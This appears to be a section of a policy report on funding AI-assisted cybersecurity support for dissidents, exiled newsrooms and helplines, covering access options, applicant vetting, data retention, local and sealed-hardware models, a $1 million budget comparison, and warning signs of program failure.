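| Form of priority | Most groups write no software | Patches help more | The help might save more lives elsewhere | Someone must judge legitimacy |
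|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model access | Fails, except for groups that build tools | Fails for most groups | Weak, because most groups would gain little | Fails, because the AI company must judge every group |
| Access for intermediaries | Survives, because analysts can use it on malware and logs | Mostly survives, because intermediaries also deal with phishing and can report exploits | Survives if the number is small | Partly survives, because people who know the groups decide |
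| Priority for the software they depend on | Survives | Survives, because it produces patches | Survives, because patches protect everyone | Mostly survives, because only the choice of software is at issue |
| Money for staff | Survives | Mostly survives, because staff can get patches installed | Partly survives, because the money has other uses | Partly survives, because a funder must choose |

Direct access is the worst option. It makes sense for groups that write their own tools, but they can already apply to the existing programs as software developers, without special status.

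The best option is to give priority to the software that high-risk groups use. Much of this is already happening, since Apple and Google use AI to search their own code, but smaller tools can be missed. A messaging app with two million users is normally too small for Glasswing, but if many of those users are dissidents, a flaw in the app could do exceptional harm. AI companies could correct for this by considering who uses the software as well as how many people use it, without having to vet individual activists. CSIS makes a related point about cloud services, which let small organizations share the defenses that large corporations get. A newsroom that moves its files from an old office server to a major cloud provider gets some of this protection automatically, though a stolen password still lets an intruder in.

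Intermediaries can provide help that patches can't, such as examining a phone or recovering an account. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* similarly recommends shared services to small and medium-sized businesses, because few can build a capable team of their own.

In its September announcement, OpenAI described a similar pilot for another sector with MS-ISAC, which shares warnings among thousands of American public bodies. The pilot gives a first group of water systems and government offices access to OpenAI's models, training and practical help. NGO-ISAC does similar work for nonprofits and could host the same kind of pilot. However, its members include many foundations and think tanks with IT staff, and an exiled newsroom might need a helpline instead.

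Some groups would prefer not to depend on an AI company. HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026) announces a shared service for nonprofits that document state violence and other abuses. The cooperative plans to build its own AI infrastructure, so no company could cut it off, as Anthropic had to cut off its foreign users in June. If it relies on open models, though, its members will be using models about half a year behind the best closed ones.

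Funding for staff doesn't depend on which AI model is most capable. The book *Cybersecurity for NGOs* (2026) argues that civil society's greatest weakness in cyber defense is economic, because helpline staff and software maintainers are burning out while relying on short, restrictive grants. Cloudflare's *Cyberattacks against civil society* cites a 2025 finding by NetHope, a network of aid organizations, that fewer than a third of nonprofits considered their security budgets adequate.

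Funders would still have to decide who gets the money. In *Closing the cyber equity gap*, Bosco, Daniel and Reitinger (2026) favor pooled funds, which let several donors share that decision. Bosco and Reitinger have a stake in this approach, since Bosco's organization received a pilot grant from the Common Good Cyber Fund and Reitinger chairs the fund's advisory committee. But a pooled fund makes it harder for one company or government to exclude a group it dislikes.

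Intermediaries need both staff and models. A helpline with no free analyst can't take on another case even if it has a powerful model, whereas a new analyst can help people on the first day with the helpline's existing tools. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest training specialists through a public service program and sending them to organizations that couldn't afford to hire them. Claude Corps shows that an AI company can pay for people as well as credits. At its average cost of $150,000 per fellow, Anthropic could fund 50 security specialists, twice the staff of Access Now's helpline, for $7.5 million a year. It would have to place them outside the United States as well, and let them work on securing logins and old phones even when that involves no AI.

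## Setting up AI-assisted support and checking that it works

Suppose a foundation or an AI company has $1 million to spend over one year on protecting high-risk groups, and wants AI to do some of the work. The money could easily go to credits that nobody uses, or to compiling a list of dissidents that somebody steals. The funder can avoid much of this risk by making a few decisions before it accepts applications.

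### Who qualifies and who delivers the help

The eligibility rule should be simple enough for a busy person to apply in a few minutes. It can be based on whether a leak of the group's records could get someone jailed, attacked or killed, rather than on legal registration, which a dissident circle doesn't have. Access Now's *Computer Security Events and Incidents Definition* lists further questions that helpline staff ask about each request, such as whether the person is nonviolent, whether helping would put either side at risk, and whether the helpline can afford it. Staff then decide by hand how urgent the case is and how much harm it could do.

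The rule should also cover age. According to Access Now's *Template to inform clients about our vetting process*, the helpline's services are not intended for people under 18. Daybreak has the same age limit for individuals. A student movement like Serbia's may well include 17-year-olds, so the funder should decide in advance who will help them.

For most groups, the best channel for support is an intermediary they already know, but not all of them monitor for intrusions. Access Now, for example, waits for people to report a problem and doesn't monitor their devices or networks. A funder that wants to catch intrusions before the victims notice has to pay someone else to do the monitoring, such as the provider that runs a group's email.

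### Why identity checks can endanger applicants

AI companies usually check applicants by asking for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company accepts only physical government photo IDs and rejects photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. A recent exile may have only a temporary paper ID, and asking her government for a new passport may reveal where she is living.

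A verification company called Persona holds the ID images and selfies on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic says it can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and that it doesn't share them with anyone else unless valid legal process requires it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy also covers facial geometry templates, measurements that software can use to recognize a face.

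These terms are fairly ordinary for a commercial service, but they would be dangerous in a program that admitted only people at risk. Its membership records would be a list of dissidents, with their legal names and photographs, and a hostile government would have good reason to steal it.

### Why impostors will apply

The funder can't accept every applicant, because a hostile government also has good reason to apply. Access Now vets new clients partly because an adversary could trick its staff into releasing information or get a foothold in its systems. An adversary could also report fake incidents to take staff time away from real victims.

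Spies already pose as people activists trust. The ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reports that someone impersonating Yi-Shan Chen, the editor in chief of a Taiwanese news magazine, contacted Kuochun Hung. Hung suspected the person was a Chinese spy. The ICIJ investigated with help from Citizen Lab and found that the incident was part of a wider campaign.

### Three ways to limit the risk

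**Referral** relies on people who already know the applicant. Access Now's *First reply*, a template for answering new clients, asks for two people who can vouch for them. Staff give trusted contacts the applicant's name, email address and organization, but not the reason for the request. This can work for someone without a passport, and an impostor would have to fool people who know the field.

Referral also has drawbacks. The contacts learn that the person has asked for help, which could be dangerous if one of them is careless or has been hacked. Access Now's *First response, Email to Client* therefore lets people ask to opt out of vetting. Groups that nobody in the network knows will find it hardest to get in. An attacker can also forge a referral. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, describes hackers who used lookalike domains to impersonate organizations and write to those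 organizations' partners. Staff should confirm each referral by calling a number they had before the email arrived.

**Checks that keep no records** would reduce what an intruder could steal. A trusted group could look at an applicant's documents on a video call, save nothing, and give her a one-time code. The AI company would know which group had issued the code but not who was using it. No helpline or AI company appears to have published results from such a system. Its main weaknesses are that nobody could review a mistaken approval and that a rejected impostor could try again with a different checker. If someone misused a code, the company could suspend all codes from the group that issued it, but this would also cut off legitimate users.

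Even trusted helplines keep some records. Access Now's *2.3 Record Retentions* states that the helpline stores clients' requests and personal information on its own servers and keeps encrypted backups for up to 30 days. A funder should ask how long an intermediary keeps these records and whether it could keep fewer.

**Outputs-only access**, as in Anthropic's managed service option, makes a mistaken approval less harmful because an impostor cannot prompt the model. But a spyware vendor could pose as a victim and submit an infected phone to learn whether the laboratory detects its product. Applicants therefore still need some vetting, and reports to new clients should not detail how examiners found the spyware.

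For most programs, the best combination is to use referrals to decide who gets help and outputs-only access to limit the damage from mistakes. Checking applicants without keeping records makes the most sense for people who would be in danger if anyone learned they had applied.

### What the AI company can see and keep

Commercial AI services generally receive everything a user types or uploads in readable form. In June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers who were previously exempt (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). By default, no employee can read them. A small group of reviewers can do so if, for example, an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is logged. Anthropic may keep flagged material longer.

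A forensic laboratory's ordinary work looks suspicious. A system that searches for malicious code may well flag an examiner who uploads spyware from a dissident's phone, so the conversations that a human reviewer is most likely to read are some of the most sensitive.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic backed away from the data retention requirement in September after businesses complained. But the rules for its Cyber Verification Program still require retention by default. Some organizations are exempt, but only for internal use, so the exemption may not cover a helpline's work on other people's phones. A helpline should get a written answer on whether it does before uploading anything from a client.

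OpenAI keeps logs from its API, the service that lets customers' own software use its models, for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts and responses. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Customers need separate approval for this, even if they have been admitted to Daybreak.

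Even under zero retention, files that a customer stores through OpenAI's file service can remain there until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. If an analyst uploads a phone backup and forgets to delete it, every message in the backup can stay there too.

### What a court or government can demand

Both companies say they give user data to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. OpenAI adds that the process must be consistent with international human rights law. This could help a dissident whose own government asks for her data, but a valid order from an American court would be much harder to resist.

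OpenAI received 75 government requests for content, such as conversations, in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, content requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. It also received seven preservation requests, which ask a company to keep data it might otherwise delete. Microsoft had to disclose business customers' content in 45 cases in the same period.

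These numbers show that companies usually comply with requests for content, but they are tiny compared with the number of users and don't show whether any of the requests concerned activists. People involved in civil lawsuits can also seek data from OpenAI, so a businessman suing a newsroom for libel could try to get its conversations with a model. OpenAI says that, where the law allows, it will notify users before disclosing data in such a case.

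A funder should pay for zero retention where it is available, because conversations are safest when nobody stores them. Otherwise, it should tell staff to remove names, phone numbers and message texts before using a commercial model. Removing names may not anonymize a log of visited websites, because the sites themselves can identify a person.

### Running an open model locally

A group can avoid relying on an AI company by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computer. Its prompts stay on that computer, and no company can close its account. The group can also keep the same version of the model for years, which helps if a court asks it to repeat an analysis.

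The Technology Freedom Cooperative plans to do this for five organizations in the United States, Mexico and Puerto Rico. According to HRDAG, one of the five, the cooperative will own its hardware, test whether models are accurate enough for human rights work, and train members to run and secure the systems. The U.S.-based MacArthur Foundation supports it. The cooperative will serve its founding members first, so an exiled newsroom can't expect help from it soon.

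The cooperative is also spreading its computers and backups across Canada, the United States, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Europe so that no single jurisdiction controls the data. Puerto Rico adds less protection than Canada, Mexico or Europe because US federal law applies there too. But a copy in Canada or Europe could survive a raid on an American office, so the arrangement would be worthwhile even without AI.

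A group that runs an open model on its own server gives up some model quality, since open models trail the best closed ones by several months. It also has to patch the server, control who can log in and detect intruders, which the AI company would otherwise do. If nobody does this work, the group's most sensitive data will be less secure than it would be with the AI company. Police can also seize the server, so its storage needs encryption.

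### Models in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area of a computer's processor. The processor encrypts the data in memory, so the company that operates the machine can't read it while the model is running. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running. The user's app checks this statement before it sends anything, so the operator can't easily substitute software that records the conversation.

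The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes an AI system for activists. The foundation, an American group that supports dissidents, built it with an AI company called Finite. Since May 2026, users of its app have been able to choose between a leading corporate model, whose maker can read their prompts, and a model running in sealed hardware. The foundation hopes the choice will teach activists to think about which information needs to stay private, as they already do when deciding between email and Signal.

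This gives a small group much of the privacy of a local model without a server to maintain. The group still has to trust the chip's maker, the people who wrote the app and its own phones, where spyware could read the conversation. The operator may also be able to see who connects and when. Researchers have broken several earlier kinds of sealed hardware, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the foundation's system. A funder should pay for such a test before recommending the system for handling sources' names.

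The foundation also wants groups to build an "organizational brain", a model that reads transcripts of staff meetings, weekly reports and chat channels so that leaders can ask it questions. This seems unwise for a group with powerful enemies, at least for sensitive work, because an intruder who got into that one system could ask it the same questions.

The latest open models may be enough for drafting reports and building websites, but finding unfamiliar spyware is harder. The foundation writes that these models are all any activist needs, but its main examples are the first two tasks. It would be sensible to use commercial models for public information, local or sealed models for clients' data, and no AI for clients who object to it.

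### Choosing tasks and providing staff

The program should start with tasks that involve no confidential information and in which a mistake does little harm, such as translating public security guides or turning a software maker's warning into instructions for a newsroom. Examiners could then use a model to explain malware samples that contain no personal data. Searching a client's logs should come last.

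Before each step, staff can test the tool on old cases whose answers they know. A laboratory with 20 infected phones and 80 that it has good reason to think are clean can count how many infections the tool misses and how often the tool raises a false alarm. Pesoli and colleagues warn that when only a small circle can use a model, outsiders can't judge its false alarms or how much work it takes to check its findings. The funder should make the grant conditional on publishing these results with identifying details removed.

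Checking a tool's findings can take more time than the tool saves. If a model produces 200 findings a week and each takes half an hour to check, that is 100 hours of work, enough to occupy two and a half full-time analysts. A helpline with one free analyst should scan less or set the model to report only its highest-confidence findings.

Someone also has to carry out the fixes. Ee and Kraprayoon propose placing engineers inside organizations that can't integrate new tools themselves, and keeping people in control of critical decisions until the tools prove reliable. For a helpline, this could mean borrowing an AI company's engineer for three months to set up private storage, logins and tests. The engineer wouldn't need to see any client's data.

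### Three ways to spend $1 million

The funder could give model credits directly to groups, pay for helpline analysts who use AI tools, or buy phones and security keys. The table compares what each option would achieve in a year for groups of twelve people.

An analyst costs $150,000, the average amount Anthropic spends on each Claude Corps fellow. Phones cost $250 and keys $30, in line with the rough prices given earlier for a newsroom. The other inputs are assumptions, three of which come from the earlier newsroom example: a 20% yearly chance of a serious break-in, a 1% reduction in that risk from model access, and a 50% reduction from a specialist.

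| | Credits for groups | Analysts with AI tools | Phones and security keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | $5,000 in credits per group (assumed) | Six analysts for $900,000, plus $100,000 for AI tools (assumed) | $5,000 per group: 12 phones, 24 keys and $1,280 for delivery and setup (assumed) |
| Groups reached | 200 | 180, at 30 per analyst (assumed) | 200 |
| Break-ins expected without help | 40 | 36 | 40 |
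| Reduction in risk (assumed) | 1% | 50% | 30% |
| Break-ins prevented | 0.4 | 18 | 12 |

Changing the 20% figure wouldn't affect the ranking, because it applies to all three options. Credits come last under almost any plausible assumptions. To match the analysts, credits would have to cut each group's risk by 45%, which is hard to imagine because most groups write no software and can already use public models for everyday questions.

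The choice between analysts and equipment depends mainly on how many groups one analyst can help. An analyst who helps 30 groups a year can spend about seven working days on each. If each group takes eleven days, an analyst can help only 20, and six analysts prevent 12 break-ins, the same number as the equipment does. Access Now's preventive projects sometimes take months, so 30 may be optimistic. The funder could check this by asking analysts to record their hours for the first three months.

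Equipment also prevents more break-ins per dollar if the funder buys only what each group needs. If only four of a group's twelve phones are too old for updates, the package costs $3,000 instead of $5,000. The money then reaches 333 groups and prevents about 20 break-ins, slightly more than the analysts do. The phones and keys will also probably still be useful in the second year, after the money for the analysts' salaries has run out. But analysts, unlike equipment, can examine a phone after a threat notification or help a group whose account has just been stolen.

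The $100,000 budgeted for the analysts' AI tools could instead pay for two-thirds of another analyst, so the tools are worth buying only if they let each analyst help at least 11% more groups. That seems achievable for a helpline that handles a lot of logs and malware. A helpline that doesn't allow AI on private requests should be free to spend the money on people.

### Measures that show protection

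Helplines can measure how long people wait. At Access Now, the first reply is due within two hours, and the helpline's director gets an alert if a message goes unanswered for 90 minutes. A funder should also ask how long clients wait for a result, because a helpline can reply within minutes and then leave the case open for weeks. An average can hide these cases, so the helpline should also report its longest waits.

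The share of devices with current updates shows whether preventive work has reached people. The group has to count every device used for its work, including freelancers' phones. If 27 of 30 staff phones are up to date but only four of ten freelancers' phones are, the share is 31 out of 40, or 78%, rather than the 90% the group might report from its staff list alone.

For intrusions, the most useful measure is the number of days between the break-in and its discovery. The total number of intrusions found is harder to interpret, because it will probably rise in a successful program's first year as people start looking for them. A funder who treats that increase as failure will give grantees a reason to look less carefully.

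Credits issued and people trained are easy to count but are weak measures of protection. The number of approved users can be equally misleading. The reduced restrictions in OpenAI's Daybreak are off by default, so an organization can be approved for months without anyone using them. The number of flaws found is also a poor measure unless the report includes how many were real and how many were fixed.

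The measurements can be dangerous, because a spreadsheet that shows which newsrooms have outdated phones would be very useful to an attacker. Intermediaries should keep the details to themselves and send the funder only totals. If a total of one for a country would identify the group, they should combine that country with others.

### Early signs of failure

Most failures show up within a few months if someone looks for them. The thresholds in this table are suggestions, since no program has published tested ones.

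| Failure | Early sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Groups don't use their credits | Less than 10% spent after two months, or approved accounts that nobody has switched on | Ask what is stopping them, and move the money to staff if the contract allows |
| The model finds more than people can fix | The list of unchecked findings grows for four weeks in a row | Scan less until the list shrinks |
| An impostor gets in | A client asks how examiners detect spyware, or one new contact vouches for many applicants | Pause the case and confirm the referral through an older contact |
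| Staff trust the tool too much | Examiners stop recording disagreements with it | Mix old cases with known answers into their work |
| Analysts are overloaded | First replies are still on time, but cases stay open longer | Accept fewer cases or pay for more staff |
| The AI company cuts off access | New identity checks or a change in the rules | Switch to a second model that staff have already tested |

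A group can lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process, then apologized and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A week without the tool may disrupt an analyst's work if it comes in the middle of a case.

### When the grant ends

The most dangerous way for support to end is without the groups noticing. If a service that watches for strange logins shuts down when its funding ends, a newsroom may still believe that someone will warn it. The intermediary should tell every group the end date at the start and remind them at least three months before it.

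Six months before the funding ends, the funder should say whether it will renew. Analysts who don't know will start looking for other jobs and will take their knowledge of the clients with them. Reserving $75,000 of the $1 million would pay one analyst for another six months to finish open cases and, with each client's consent, transfer any that remain to another helpline.

When the support ends, someone also has to delete clients' files from the AI company's storage, cancel the access codes and accounts, and remove the program's staff from the groups' own systems. The groups should keep the phones and security keys, along with a list of when each phone will stop getting updates.
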